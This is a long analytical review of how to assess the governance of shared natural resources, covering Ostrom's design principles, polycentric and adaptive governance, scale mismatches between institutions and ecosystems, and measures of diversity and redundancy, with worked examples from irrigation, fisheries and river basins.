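Dipierri and Zikos (2020), in *The Role of Common-Pool Resources' Institutional Robustness in a Collective Action Dilemma*, tested how groups handle change. Thirty small-scale farmers in north-west Argentina played an irrigation game for money in six groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, players received 10 tokens, which they could keep or spend on maintaining a shared canal. The canal lost 25 percentage points of capacity every round and delivered no water below 45%. Players then took water in order from the top of the canal to the bottom and earned money from the crops their water would grow. They could talk for a minute before each round. The water supply was steady for the first 10 rounds and varied in the last 10.

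The farmers also rated their real irrigation systems on the first six principles, giving a score from 0 to 6. In the table, 0% is what a group would earn if everyone were selfish, and 100% is a benchmark for full cooperation, which a group could slightly exceed.

| Group | Score for its real irrigation system | Result with steady water | Result with varying water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.65 | 80% | 105% |
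| 2 | 4.50 | 27% | 77% |
| 4 | 3.85 | 20% | 58% |
| 5 | 2.85 | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 66% | 58% |
| 6 | 2.60 | 21% | 88% |

Group 1 had the highest score and did best when the water varied, as Ostrom's theory would suggest. Its members belonged to a water association that voted on rules at monthly meetings, and they said disputes had sometimes turned violent before the association existed. But Group 5 did almost as well and earned the most overall, despite a score rated "fragile" on the researchers' scale. Its members farmed plots inside a large farm whose managers controlled the irrigation rules, and they had no system of penalties. Across the six groups, the correlation between the score and performance when the water varied is only about 0.35, which could easily be chance in a sample this small.

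Dipierri and Zikos suggest that Group 5 made up for its weak institutions with trust, youth, good communication and experience of working together. The role of trust is doubtful, because Group 5's average trust rating was 3.6, below the average of 4.0 for all the farmers. Group 4 also lived and worked on the large farm and reported much higher trust, yet it earned the least.

The game is also an imperfect test of adaptation. Five of the six groups came closer to the benchmark after the water began to vary, perhaps because they had already practised for 10 rounds. Group 1 coped by investing heavily in the canal whatever the conditions, and Dipierri and Zikos thought its strong institutions might have made it less flexible. Investing this way is sensible for surviving a drought, but it doesn't show that the group would change its rules if it needed to.

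*Assessing the institutional foundations of adaptive water governance in South India* (Vallury, Shin and colleagues, 2022) tested the principles using new data instead of published cases. In 50 farming villages with shared reservoirs, field staff read the water associations' records, interviewed committee members, and held separate discussions with men and women who were not on the committee. Highly successful villages had 7.9 of the 11 parts on average, moderately successful ones 6.5 and the least successful 5.7. More successful villages also had more of the parts in the earlier studies, but the gap there was about twice as large.

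Only three of the 50 villages had monitors accountable to the users, which was the part of the design principles with the best ratio in Cox's review. At least 34 of the 37 highly successful villages therefore succeeded without such monitors. Vallury and colleagues suggest that a non-profit organization that had helped the villages write their rules may have acted as an outside supervisor. If so, an outside body can sometimes substitute for a missing principle, at least for as long as it stays.

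The study also used QCA, leaving out accountable monitors because they were rare. Villages with all 10 other parts tended to succeed whatever their population or reservoir size. Small villages could succeed without graduated sanctions, perhaps because neighbours or a village leader could settle matters informally. Vallury and colleagues call eight of the parts necessary because they appear in every successful combination the analysis found. That claim seems too strong. Those combinations account for less than half of the success in the sample, so many villages must have succeeded in some other way.

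The sample leans heavily towards success, with only six villages in the lowest group. One field worker collected the data for each village, and nobody checked whether a second person would have coded them the same way. The study compared the state of each reservoir and its canals with 15 to 20 years earlier, which is better than a single snapshot. But a village could score well by keeping old canals in good repair, so the study still measures upkeep more than adaptation.

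*Blueprints for Success* (Baggio and Epstein, 2025), a conference abstract, describes a project that uses language models to relate the principles to conflict, inequality and the state of resources in more than 2,000 published articles. It gives no results yet. A sample that large could cover far more combinations, but a language model can't recover what the original researchers never recorded. Since two human teams disagreed about the same cases, the project will also need to check the model's coding carefully.

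### What a score can tell an assessor

Suppose the invented canal scores 9 out of 11. Judging by past cases, its farmers are more likely to look after it well than the farmers of a canal that scores 4. The score doesn't give the odds, because nobody has followed a random sample of canals over time.

It matters which two parts are missing. A canal without nested organizations and graduated sanctions may be fine, particularly if it is small and is the only one on its stream, but a canal with the same total is probably in trouble if its guard answers to nobody and the farms at the bottom end do digging work for water they never get. An assessor should therefore report the missing parts by name and ask the farmers whether something else does the same job.

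The total score is a poor guide to whether the farmers could adapt. If ten of them drilled private wells next year, the canal might still score 9 while the groundwater ran out. To judge their ability to adapt, the assessor could ask when the farmers last changed an important rule, what prompted the change and how long it took. The assessor could also ask what the farmers don't measure, since the Spanish communities had active monitors and still could not track their groundwater.

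It is also unclear how far the principles apply beyond communities. Cox and colleagues thought that several of them, including matching benefits to contributions and settling disputes cheaply, might work at higher levels of government, but they could not test this with their cases. Others have applied the principles more widely without such a test. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, applies them to AI governance.

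## Assessing polycentric and adaptive governance

The association that divides a stream among several canals is a simple case of polycentric governance, in which many decision centres are formally independent but take one another into account. The idea is older than Elinor Ostrom's eight principles and began in work on cities. Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Tiebout and Warren (1961) wrote when reformers saw the overlapping governments of a typical American metropolis as a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge them into one large unit.

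Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors thought the patchwork might work well. Towns could compete for residents, contract with one another, cooperate on some tasks, take their disputes to court, and buy services they could not produce themselves. Carlisle (2018) explains in *Governing Complexity* that the body that provides a public service need not produce it, so a small town can have clean water without owning a treatment plant.

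The 1961 paper treated it as an open question, to be investigated case by case, whether a particular city's governments worked as a system. Many later researchers have been less careful. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023) note in *Empirical research on polycentric governance* that in a number of case studies, researchers assumed good results without checking.

### Polycentric or just fragmented

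Suppose a power company with a dam, a farmers' drainage board, a city and two small towns share a river. Each has its own budget and makes its own decisions. In one case, the company opens the dam's gates without warning, the farmers deepen their ditches so that water leaves their fields faster, and the city raises its wall. Each decision makes flooding worse for someone downstream. In the other case, the company warns the towns a day ahead, the farmers need the city's agreement before they deepen a ditch, and a regional court settles disputes.

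An organization chart would look the same for both valleys, but only the second is polycentric. *Seeing Polycentrically*, by Blomquist and Schröder, calls the alternative a "polycentric mess". It cautions that two agencies may coordinate just to stay out of each other's way, and that there may be no coordination even where a committee exists to provide it, because nobody attends. An assessor therefore has to find out what the bodies do as well as what the rules say.

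A valley can also fail to be polycentric because its governing bodies have too little independence. If a ministry can create or abolish each one and dictate how it works, the ministry is the only centre, however many bodies there are. Carlisle stresses that independence in practice matters more than independence in law. A central government may hand duties to local bodies but keep control of the results through grants and reporting requirements.

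### How many centres could help or hurt

The main argument for polycentric governance is that it lets people try several things at once. In a valley that floods, one town might restore a wetland, another might raise its houses on piers, and a city might rely on its wall. After the next flood, they can compare results. A single agency that built walls everywhere would learn only about walls, and if walls were a mistake, the whole valley would suffer.

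Local bodies may also know more and act sooner. The drainage board's members know which fields flood first, and they can change a rule about ditches without waiting for the capital. If one body fails, another may be able to take over. For example, if the city's river gauge breaks, the dam operator still has one.

The most obvious drawback of polycentric governance is the effort coordination takes. Five bodies make 10 pairs that may need to talk to each other, and ten bodies make 45. *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2017) adds that bodies can pursue conflicting policies until nothing gets done, and that neighbouring communities may relax their rules on building in risky places to attract investors.

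Overlapping responsibilities can also make it easier for governing bodies to neglect their work. Carlisle describes a study by Evan Lieberman of infectious disease control in the Eastern Cape of South Africa, where several bodies had the same or similar tasks. Each body had a reason to leave the work to the others, and citizens could not tell whom to blame when nobody did it. Overlap provides a backup but also makes free riding and blame shifting easier, and an assessor can't tell which effect is stronger by counting how many bodies share a task.

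Researchers disagree about whether polycentric governance makes capture, meaning control by a powerful interest, easier or harder. Having many decision-making bodies may favor a company whose large legal department can attend every meeting over a tenants' group that may manage one a year. But Benjamin Sovacool has suggested that a narrow interest will find it harder to capture several levels of government than one. Both views seem plausible, and which is right probably depends on whether the levels monitor each other.

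### Conditions for adapting

Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby, the dissertation's supervisor, published a model in 2019 of the conditions under which polycentric governance should deliver its benefits. The dissertation links five of them most directly to adaptive capacity. In the river valley, they would look like this:

- **Different approaches.** The towns and the city really do try different things. Independent bodies can all copy the same wall, and then there is nothing to compare.
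- **General rules.** Some rules bind everyone but leave room for experiments and for new bodies to join.
- **Places to deliberate and learn.** People from different bodies and levels of government meet, or at least know one another well enough to share results.
- **Accountability.** Residents can punish a body that performs badly.
- **Several ways to settle disputes.** Neighbours can use an informal mediator for a small quarrel and a court for a large one.

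Two further conditions concern whether the centres' authority matches the problem they face, which is a question of scale.

The list is a good guide to what to ask about, but there is no basis yet for turning it into a score. Carlisle says the literature is not developed enough to separate necessary conditions from merely helpful ones. The dissertation applies the model to small-scale fishing on the northern reefs of the Pacific island nation of Palau and finds that missing features partly explain why governance there falls short. That is one case, and how the arrangement came about also seemed to matter.

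### Adaptive governance

Polycentricity describes who makes decisions, while adaptive governance means adjusting the rules through monitoring, learning and collaboration as the system changes. Neither requires the other, so a single national agency could try to govern adaptively, and the authorities in a polycentric valley could fail to.

Thomas Dietz, Elinor Ostrom and Paul Stern wrote in 2003 that adaptive governance requires reliable information, ways to handle conflict, rules that people obey, working infrastructure and a readiness to change. They recommended structured discussion among scientists, resource users and the public, and thought conflict could help people learn if it was kept under control. In 2005, Carl Folke and colleagues focused more on leaders, informal networks and organizations that connect different groups, and on crises as opportunities for change.

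Planners like adaptive governance, but researchers still dispute how much it achieves, partly because few of them have observed a full cycle of trying something, checking the result and adjusting. Research on learning in water agencies has the same gap.

Longer comparisons are more revealing. Baldwin and colleagues describe a comparison of two lobster fisheries. In Maine, fishers could change the rules based on how well they had worked. In Nova Scotia this feedback was weaker, and the governance system declined over time. Baldwin and colleagues also describe research on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, where a polycentric arrangement kept changing, but in small, unintended and harmful ways. An assessor who counted rule changes would have wrongly credited that arrangement with adapting.

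### River basins compared

The EU-funded Twin2Go project collected comparable data on 29 cases, each a river basin or one country's part of a basin. Its main study, *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity* (2012), reports better performance where power was distributed but coordination was effective. In 2014, Claudia Pahl-Wostl and Christian Knieper used 27 of the basins to study adaptation to climate change.

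*Comparative case study analysis* (Pahl-Wostl, Basurto and Villamayor-Tomas) describes how that study sorted basins into four types by decentralization and coordination.

| | Authorities coordinate | Authorities don't coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **Power is spread out** | Polycentric | Fragmented |
| **Power is concentrated** | Centralized and coordinated | Centralized and uncoordinated |

*A Comparative Analysis of Water Governance, Water Management, and Environmental Performance* (Knieper and Pahl-Wostl 2016) bases its coding on seven indicators in three groups. Distribution of power covers how the basin allocates functions and authority, how centralized it is (which counts double), and its technical capacity and economies of scale. Vertical coordination covers contact between levels of government and the involvement of local governments. Horizontal coordination covers contact between authorities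 at the same level and how well the country's water laws fit together.

Each indicator gets a score from 0 to 1. In the 2016 paper, the overall polycentricity score is halfway between the mean of the three group scores and the lowest one, so a weak group lowers it more than it would lower the mean. Three invented basins illustrate this effect.

| Basin | Power spread out | Vertical coordination | Horizontal coordination | Mean | Overall score |
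|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polycentric | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fragmented | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Centralized and coordinated | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

An ordinary mean would rate the centralized basin almost as polycentric as the first basin. Including the lowest group brings the centralized basin's score below 0.5, and only basins above 0.5 count as more polycentric than not. This method is a compromise between averaging and the strict weakest-link rule, and it suits a concept that requires several things at once.

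Pahl-Wostl and Knieper used QCA to look for paths to good adaptation. According to Baldwin and colleagues' summary, places that combined dispersed authority with effective coordination were better able to manage climate-related challenges. Authority over the Pearl River in China was also dispersed, but those who held it competed intensely for resources and had little incentive to cooperate. Carlisle reports that this undermined their ability to adapt.

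The weak point is how the project judged performance. Its data came from a questionnaire and describe the basins in about 2010. A basin with a good score appeared to be dealing well with climate change at the time, but that doesn't show it lost less in a later drought. If the same people answered the questions about governance and performance, a generally favourable opinion of a basin could also have raised both scores.

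### Good governance beside dirty rivers

The 2016 paper tested two further links in 29 basins, nearly all from the same project. The first was between polycentric governance and good water management, which here meant responding to pollution incidents, monitoring water quality and river flow, and understanding the groundwater. Polycentric governance went with good management in countries that also had high incomes and little corruption. This combination had a consistency of 0.88, where 1 would mean that it was always enough for good management.

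Six basins followed the path: the Dutch Rhine, the Thames, the Elbe, the Norrström in Sweden, the Upper Guadiana in Spain and the American part of the Rio Grande. All are in rich countries and under heavy human use. The sample contained no poor, polycentric basin with little corruption and heavy use, so it can't show whether such a basin would need the money. Four other basins, including the Volga and the Tisza, had fairly good management without following the path.

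The second link, between good management and a healthy river, did not hold. The original Twin2Go study had already found no clear connection between governance and the state of the environment, and several basins in good condition had poor governance. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl found that light human use alone was enough to predict a good environment, with a consistency of 0.89. The Okavango in Namibia and the Inner Niger Delta in Mali were in fairly good condition despite poor management. None of the eight basins with light use had good management, probably because people tend to introduce it only after a river is in trouble.

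Governance may still be useful, since a badly polluted river with an excellent agency may improve every year and still be dirtier than a river that hardly anyone uses. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl recommend measuring how much a river has improved or deteriorated, accounting for the pressure on it.

Twin2Go's partners nonetheless advised governments and donors to spread authority across levels and strengthen coordination. The research organization adelphi (2011), which took part, cautioned that practices moved from one basin to another might need many years to mature. An assessment two years after a reform may therefore be too early to show whether it worked.

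### What the wider literature supports

Baldwin and colleagues reviewed 179 empirical articles on polycentric governance published from 2006 to 2020 and closely analysed the findings of 112. Water and climate were the most common subjects. The table gives their rough counts for the claims most relevant to adaptation.

| Claim about polycentric governance | Articles that support it | Qualification |
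|---|---|---|
| It encourages experiments and learning | Nearly a dozen | At least five noted that this is not automatic |
| It helps people withstand outside shocks | Several | Depends on coordination and shared information |
| It allows rules that suit local conditions | At least three | Support was sometimes only partial |
| It is costly to coordinate | At least a dozen | Costs to participants may fall with experience |
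| It weakens accountability | At least eight | Depends on how new bodies fit in with old ones |
| It excludes marginalized groups | At least seven | Several concerned new participatory bodies in poorer countries |
| Powerful interests can manipulate it | At least four | At least two discussed how it might prevent this |

These counts don't show how well the evidence supports each claim, because only 33 articles stated a hypothesis or proposition, and most did not set out to test any of these claims. Researchers also chose cases that interested them, and most studied just one. A study of one valley with many decision-making centres, for example, can't show whether a single agency would have done better there.

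The counts make it hard to treat polycentricity as good in itself. An index that added a point for every independent body would count the drawbacks of polycentricity in a system's favor along with the benefits. How well polycentric arrangements adapt also depends on the type of threat. In one comparison that Baldwin and colleagues cite, they adapted better to changes in water conditions than to changes in energy prices.

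Having many centres of decision-making may also make large changes harder, because each centre can block them. Lamijo and Purwana (2026), in *The governance paradox*, report that fast-growing coastal cities that rely on polycentric governance often fail to achieve transformative adaptation. For example, the people of a valley could be good at improving their walls and ditches but unable to agree on moving a town.

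The most serious gap is that most of the studies covered two years or less. Suppose a serious flood has a 10% chance of happening in any year. A two-year study then has a 19% chance of including at least one flood, but only a 1% chance of including the two needed to see whether people learned from the first. Over 20 years, the chance of at least two floods is about 61%. Most of these studies could therefore describe meetings and new rules, but could seldom check whether they helped in the next crisis.

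Baldwin and colleagues found no study that directly tested whether polycentric systems accumulate successful adjustments over the long term. Correctability would require something close to that accumulation.

### Who has power over the decisions

Two valleys with the same governing bodies, rules and meetings can still make different decisions because power is distributed differently among the participants. Morrison and colleagues argue that research on polycentric governance has described the links between institutions in much more detail than how power operates through them. They distinguish three kinds of power, each of which leaves different evidence.

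Power by design is the formal authority to make rules, tax and allocate money. In Australia's Murray–Darling Basin, which covers four states and a federal territory, the national government relied on its authority to enforce an international wetlands treaty when it imposed a new water law despite the states' political manoeuvring. An assessor can find this power in laws, budgets and staff numbers. It sometimes helps polycentric governance. Morrison and colleagues cite research on energy and climate policy in Denmark, Brazil, Bangladesh and China in which successful polycentric approaches depended on "a central state willing to levy taxes, implement regulations, and invest in innovation".

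Pragmatic power comes from the day-to-day work of carrying out and interpreting the rules. Brazil's river basin committees limit members to two years as the representative of any one sector, so that nobody accumulates too much influence. Well-connected members get around this by arranging to represent a different sector each time. They crowd out other people, but they also remember what the committee tried before, which helps it learn. An assessor could not discover this from the membership rules alone, and so has to interview people and watch them work.

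Framing power is the ability to define the problem. In the 1980s, California agencies dominated by legal experts interpreted the state's coastal law to allow defences for buildings in imminent danger from erosion. Seawalls became the most common defence, and engineered structures came to cover about 12% of the coast. Oregon, Maine and North Carolina ban seawalls wholly or partly. An assessor can detect framing power by reading old plans to see which options they left out, and by checking which professions the staff come from.

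Framing power, the power to define the problem, probably matters most for correcting mistakes. If only wall engineers define the problem, five independent agencies may all test nothing but walls.

### What an assessor should record

Blomquist and Schröder recommend working through a series of questions instead of comparing a place with an ideal model, since polycentric arrangements vary so much. Their questions and the evidence above suggest a fairly short record for the river valley:

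- **Who decides what.** List each body, its powers and its sources of money, and note who could overrule or abolish it.
- **Contact in practice.** Find the last time one body changed a decision because of another. If nobody can think of an example, the valley is probably fragmented.
- **Experiments.** Note which bodies are trying different things, who compares the results and whether anyone has copied a success or dropped a failure.
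- **Overlap.** For each important task, ask who would step in if the usual body failed, and whom residents would hold responsible if nobody did.
- **Disputes.** Record how the last serious one ended, how long it took and what it cost the weaker side.
- **Power.** Record who controls the budget, who carries out the rules, whose expertise defined the problem and who could not afford to attend.
- **Pressure and results.** Record how heavily people use the river and whether its condition is getting better or worse, as well as how good it is now.
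- **Dates.** Record when people noticed each problem and when they changed a rule, over at least two floods. This may mean using archives from before the assessor arrived.

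## Checking whether institutions match the scale of the problem

The authorities along a river can cooperate well and still fail to protect it. The pollution may come from farms outside their area, or they may need ten years to agree on a rule when the fish could be gone in five. Researchers call this a scale mismatch, a poor fit between an institution's area, pace or function and those of the problem it governs. *The Problem of Fit between Ecosystems and Institutions* (Folke, Pritchard and colleagues, 2007) uses "the problem of fit" more broadly, for how people and ecosystems affect each other across different areas, periods and levels of organization.

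Under a widely used definition from Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006), a scale mismatch exists when the scale of environmental variation and the scale of the responsible organization are aligned in a way that makes the social-ecological system work inefficiently, lose an important part or stop performing some function. Because the definition requires harm, researchers cannot identify a mismatch from a map alone. An agency that covers ten separate bays, for example, is mismatched only if that arrangement causes one of these problems.

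### Area, pace and function

Maine's sea urchin fishery had a spatial mismatch. For *Modeling fine scale urchin and kelp dynamics*, Johnson, Wilson and colleagues (2013) interviewed fishers and scientists to build a computer model of the fishery. Urchins live in patches that change over tens to a few hundred metres, almost independently of one another. The state's rules were nearly uniform along the coast, so they did little to protect any particular patch. A diver who left some urchins to grow would probably lose them to the next boat, and fishers cleared one patch after another.

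A temporal mismatch affects reindeer herding in Norrbotten, the northernmost county of Sweden. In winter the reindeer depend on lichen-rich old forest, and they prefer areas with more stands over 80 years old. Foresters usually log a stand when it is 70 to 120 years old, so it often disappears soon after it becomes useful to the herders. *"Generality of mis-fit"?* (Keskitalo, Horstkotte and colleagues, 2016) reports that 73% of the county's forest stands are younger than 70 years. Governments can also plan over too short a period. SARAS Institute (2020) gives the example of elephants and oaks, which need consistent policies for far longer than an electoral term of five or six years.

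In a functional mismatch, the scope of the solution does not fit the process that causes the problem. The authority that runs Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, for example, can control who fishes, dives or builds there, but it has no direct power over the main known threats, which are climate change and polluted runoff from the land. Cumming and Dobbs (2020) make this point in *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales*, a study that is otherwise about mismatches in area.

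### Laying one map over another

The simplest check for a spatial mismatch is to draw jurisdictions and ecological boundaries on the same map and see where they cross. If a watershed lies in three counties, the map shows which three governments would have to agree.

Cumming and Dobbs went further and compared the areas covered by permissions with the sizes of the park's natural features. They mapped 10,030 permissions that the park authority had granted between 2007 and 2017 for activities such as tourism, research and fishing. The permissions fell into two groups by size. The smaller ones, about 72% of the total, typically covered 16 square kilometres, and the rest typically covered about 99,000. The park's reefs, islands and rocks had a median area of only 0.4 square kilometres, so even the smaller permissions typically covered an area about 40 times as large.

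Yet by most accounts the park is well managed, though Dobbs works for the park authority. Cumming and Dobbs suggest that rules may work better when they cover a wider area than the resource. For example, a biologist with permission to collect a sponge from any of four reefs can stop after finding it on the first. Cumming and Dobbs accept that the same freedom could allow overuse.

The comparison of permissions with the habitats between the reefs is less convincing. The paper gives these 42 habitats a typical area of 0.48 square kilometres, which can hardly be right, because 42 areas of about that size would cover only about 20 of the park's 348,000 square kilometres. If the true areas are in the thousands of square kilometres, most permissions were smaller than the habitats around them, and the finding holds only for features such as reefs and islands.

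Even perfect measurements wouldn't show whether an institution matches the scale of its problem, because nobody yet knows what a good match looks like. Cumming and Dobbs say that to find out, researchers would need similar data from many places, including badly managed ones.

### Comparing who works together with where the water flows

Organizations can make up for a boundary that doesn't fit the problem by working across it, but a map of jurisdictions doesn't show this cooperation. An assessor can look for it by drawing two networks, one linking places that affect each other, such as an upstream and a downstream watershed, and the other linking organizations that work together.

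Suppose four organizations work only in the upper watershed and five only in the lower one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs that could cooperate across the boundary. If two pairs do, the density is 2/20, or 0.10. To test whether that is low, a researcher can keep every organization in its place, shuffle the partnerships at random many times, and count how often the shuffled networks have a lower density.

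*Flowing Together* (Sayles 2015) applied this method, with 1,000 shuffles, to salmon restoration in the Whidbey Basin, part of Puget Sound in Washington State. The data covered 210 organizations and 38 small watersheds. Of 206 people invited to take a survey, 140 reported whom their organization worked with and how often each partnership was productive.

In 12 pairs of connected watersheds, local organizations in one watershed had no links with those in the other. Most of the connections between watersheds came through regional organizations, which worked in both watersheds of a pair. Throughout the basin, links among these regional organizations were denser than expected by chance. One of the weakest spots was the Swinomish Channel, an important connection for salmon, where only 1.6% of the possible links between local organizations existed, and 4.9% of those between local and regional ones.

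Sayles and Jacopo Baggio later published the study as *Social-ecological network analysis of scale mismatches in estuary watershed restoration* (2017). They found that collaboration was weakest near the shore, where partnerships were sparse and less productive. People also rated partnerships as less productive where a few organizations held the network together. The density of links had no clear relationship with productivity, so an assessor should not assume that more links are better.

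The survey covered only about 57% of the organizations. Sayles counted a link if either side reported it, but links between two organizations that both failed to answer would be missing, so some of the gaps may not be real. The ratings also measure participants' opinions of their partnerships rather than what happened to the salmon. In Sayles's earlier analysis, the ratings accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the condition of salmon habitat. Much of the damage to the habitat is older than the partnerships, so this is not a fair test of collaboration, but it does mean the study cannot show that bridging a boundary helps fish.

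### Adding up the delays

Maps and networks mostly reveal problems of area. For time, an assessor can use a simple sum. An institution can act soon enough only if

detection + agreement + implementation < time until the damage becomes irreversible

Both sides count from the moment the damage begins, which may be years before anyone notices it.

In a hypothetical fishery, a stock of 100,000 tonnes loses 7,000 tonnes a year to overfishing. Below 30,000 tonnes, predators eat so many of the young that the stock cannot recover even if all fishing stops. The stock will reach that threshold in 10 years. Detecting the decline takes four years, because the yearly surveys are imprecise and a 7% fall looks like one bad season. Agreeing on a response takes another five, because boat owners dispute the figures. Implementing it takes three more, while the government hires inspectors and buys back boats.

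| | Present system | Better surveys | Catch cuts agreed in advance | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (years) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement (years) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Implementation (years) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total delay (years)** | **12** | **10** | **8** | **6** |
| Tonnes left if the stock loses 7,000 a year | 16,000 | 30,000 | 44,000 | 58,000 |
| Tonnes left if it loses 10,000 a year | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

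The present system acts two years too late. With better surveys, it would act just as the stock reached the threshold, leaving no margin for error. The fishery would save more time by agreeing beforehand to cut catches automatically when a survey falls below a set level, because arguing over cuts causes the longest delay. But if the stock shrinks by 10,000 tonnes a year, the fishery has only seven years to act and needs both changes.

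The deadline is usually the least certain number in the sum, so an assessor should try a pessimistic deadline as well as a likely one. Some systems also keep getting worse for a while after people act. Moore, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues, in *Moving from fit to fitness for governing water in the Anthropocene*, note that such lags between action and consequence are common in water governance, and an assessor can add them as a fourth delay. Passing the test shows only that people could act in time, and they might still choose the wrong remedy. The same sum would work for damage caused by AI if anyone could estimate the deadline.

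Maine's urchin fishery has real dates to put beside the invented ones.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Exports to Japan begin, and fishers land 1.4 million pounds |
| 1992 | The state first requires a licence |
| 1993 | A minimum size and a summer closure take effect, and landings peak at about 42 million pounds |
| 1994 | The state stops issuing new licences, with nearly 3,000 divers and draggers already licensed, and divides the coast into two zones |
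| 1996 | A formal council of fishers, other industry members and scientists begins work |
| 2009 | Fishers land 3.5 million pounds |

The state took five years to require a licence and six to limit what people could catch. That was far too slow for a single patch, where kelp can grow back within two or three years after divers remove the urchins. The kelp shelters crabs, which help keep young urchins from re-establishing, and Johnson and colleagues describe kelp dominance as stable for at least a decade. An assessor who looked only at total landings would have thought the state had much more time, because catches were still rising in 1993 as fishers moved to new patches. UMaine's *Nearly Four Decades of Research Data Shows Gulf of Maine Ecosystem* reports that the fishery later lost 84% of its value and all of its full-time fishers.

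### How good the evidence is

*Institutional Fit and the Sustainability of Social–ecological Systems* (Epstein, Pittman et al., 2015) reviews the research on fit and distinguishes three kinds. Ecological fit is whether rules match the ecosystem, social fit is whether they suit the people who live under them, and social-ecological fit is whether they suit the combination. Scale mismatch is mostly a failure of ecological fit. A catch limit could match a fish stock's range exactly and still fail because fishers thought it unfair and ignored it.

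Better fit plausibly improves outcomes, but few researchers have tested the idea well. Cumming, Cumming and Redman proposed it as a hypothesis in 2006 and illustrated it with examples from southern Africa and the southern United States. Fourteen years later, Cumming and Dobbs still found few studies that had rigorously measured both the ecological and the management scales in one system. *Public Participation and Institutional Fit* criticizes the concept for not specifying what a good fit is or how to diagnose one. If researchers diagnose a mismatch only after something has gone wrong, the link between mismatch and harm is partly true by definition.

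The cases do not establish that institutions work better when they match the scale of the problem. Maine's sea urchin population collapsed under rules that covered too large an area, but the state also never limited the total catch, which alone might have caused the collapse. Cox and colleagues' review of local commons more strongly supports fitting rules to local conditions, though hindsight may have influenced some of its judgements. An assessor can reasonably investigate a mismatch, but has no good basis for raising an index score because of a close match.

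### Why no boundary fits everything

More than a century ago John Wesley Powell, the second director of the US Geological Survey, advised politicians to draw political borders along watersheds. They ignored the advice, and Sayles thinks following it today would often be a mistake. A county manages roads, schools and forests as well as water, so a border that suited the river could create new mismatches for everything else. Residents may also identify with their current county and distrust a new body. In the Whidbey Basin, the state spent several years promoting a recovery plan for the whole basin, but local organizations did not support it.

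Keskitalo and colleagues argue that misfit is normal, even within one forest. The median forest stand in Norrbotten covers 5 hectares, while the median area that reindeer prefer for activities such as grazing, calving or resting covers 2,197 hectares. A boundary that suited the foresters would be useless to the herders. People can also gain power by choosing a scale. Those who lose an argument locally, for example, may take it to an international body that can influence the local rules.

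Fit can also change with the balance of power. *How fit turns into misfit and back* compares shared pastures on floodplains in Zambia, Cameroon and Tanzania. It links good fit to flexible institutions, leadership and mutual economic benefit, and finds that the bargaining power of the people involved also matters. An assessment that was right ten years ago may therefore be wrong now, even if the boundaries on the map haven't changed.

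Most researchers reply that institutions can manage a misfit without removing it. One way is to nest small bodies inside larger ones. Fishers could look after a single ledge, for example, while the state limited the catch for the whole coast. Cumming and colleagues also think solutions usually require changes at more than one level. Another way is to rely on bridging organizations, which connect groups that would otherwise work separately, as many regional bodies do in the Whidbey Basin. Moore and colleagues would put less effort into fitting governance to a fixed boundary and more into making it flexible, responsive and able to anticipate change.

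These replies are sensible, but bridging is hard to impose. In the Whidbey Basin, partnerships based on a shared interest contributed about five and a half times as much to perceived productivity as mandated ones. An assessor who finds a committee linking two counties should therefore ask whether its members would still meet if the law did not require it.

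## Measuring diversity, redundancy and modularity

A committee that links two counties can pass on warnings and lend out pumps, but if both counties rely on the committee's flood model, an error in the model will mislead both. Whether a link helps depends on how the rest of the system is built, and an assessor can measure some of that structure directly.

A widely used checklist for building resilience starts with structure. In *Toward Principles for Enhancing the Resilience of Ecosystem Services*, Biggs, Schlüter and colleagues (2012) drew seven principles from the research literature, a workshop run as a mock court and a survey of experts. The principles are meant to protect the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as fish, clean water and flood control.

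1. Maintain diversity and redundancy.
2. Manage connectivity.
3. Manage slow variables, such as phosphorus in the soil, and feedbacks.
4. Foster an understanding of social-ecological systems as complex adaptive systems, which reorganize themselves and can change in surprising ways.
5. Encourage learning and experimentation.
6. Broaden participation.
7. Promote polycentric governance.

Biggs, Schlüter and Michael Schoon edited a book on the same seven principles in 2015. Researchers have measured diversity and connectivity more often than the other five. *Operationalization and Measurement of Social-Ecological Resilience* covers 50 attempts to measure resilience, of which 60% included some form of diversity, 50% some form of connectivity and 36% learning. Many of these measures were simple, such as the number of ways people earn a living.

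### Variety, balance and disparity

Biggs and colleagues divide diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how much there is of each) and disparity (how different the kinds are), so a simple count of kinds measures only variety.

Suppose a town gets 90% of its water from a reservoir and 5% from each of two wells. Its variety is 3, but the supply is badly balanced. Ecologists often combine variety and balance into an "effective number" of kinds, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For this town it is 1/(0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or about 1.2. With equal shares it would be 3.

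Neither figure reflects disparity. If the river that fills the reservoir also feeds the wells, one drought could empty all three.

### Different jobs and different reactions

Functional diversity is the variety of jobs that the parts of a system do. A flood agency with sirens, pumps and boats has some functional diversity because it can warn people, drain streets and rescue families. But if its only sirens fail, it can't use the pumps to warn people instead.

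*Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues, 2003) defines response diversity as the variety of reactions to change among species that contribute to the same function. In Ugandan forests, for example, mammals from mice to chimpanzees spread seeds. A local disturbance harms the smaller mammals, but the larger ones can move away and keep spreading seeds. The flood agency would gain response diversity from volunteers who knock on doors, because they could still warn people if a power cut silenced the sirens.

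Backups that lack response diversity can all fail together. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* explains that if every species in a functional group has similar traits and lives at the same scale, the whole group will probably respond to a disturbance in the same way.

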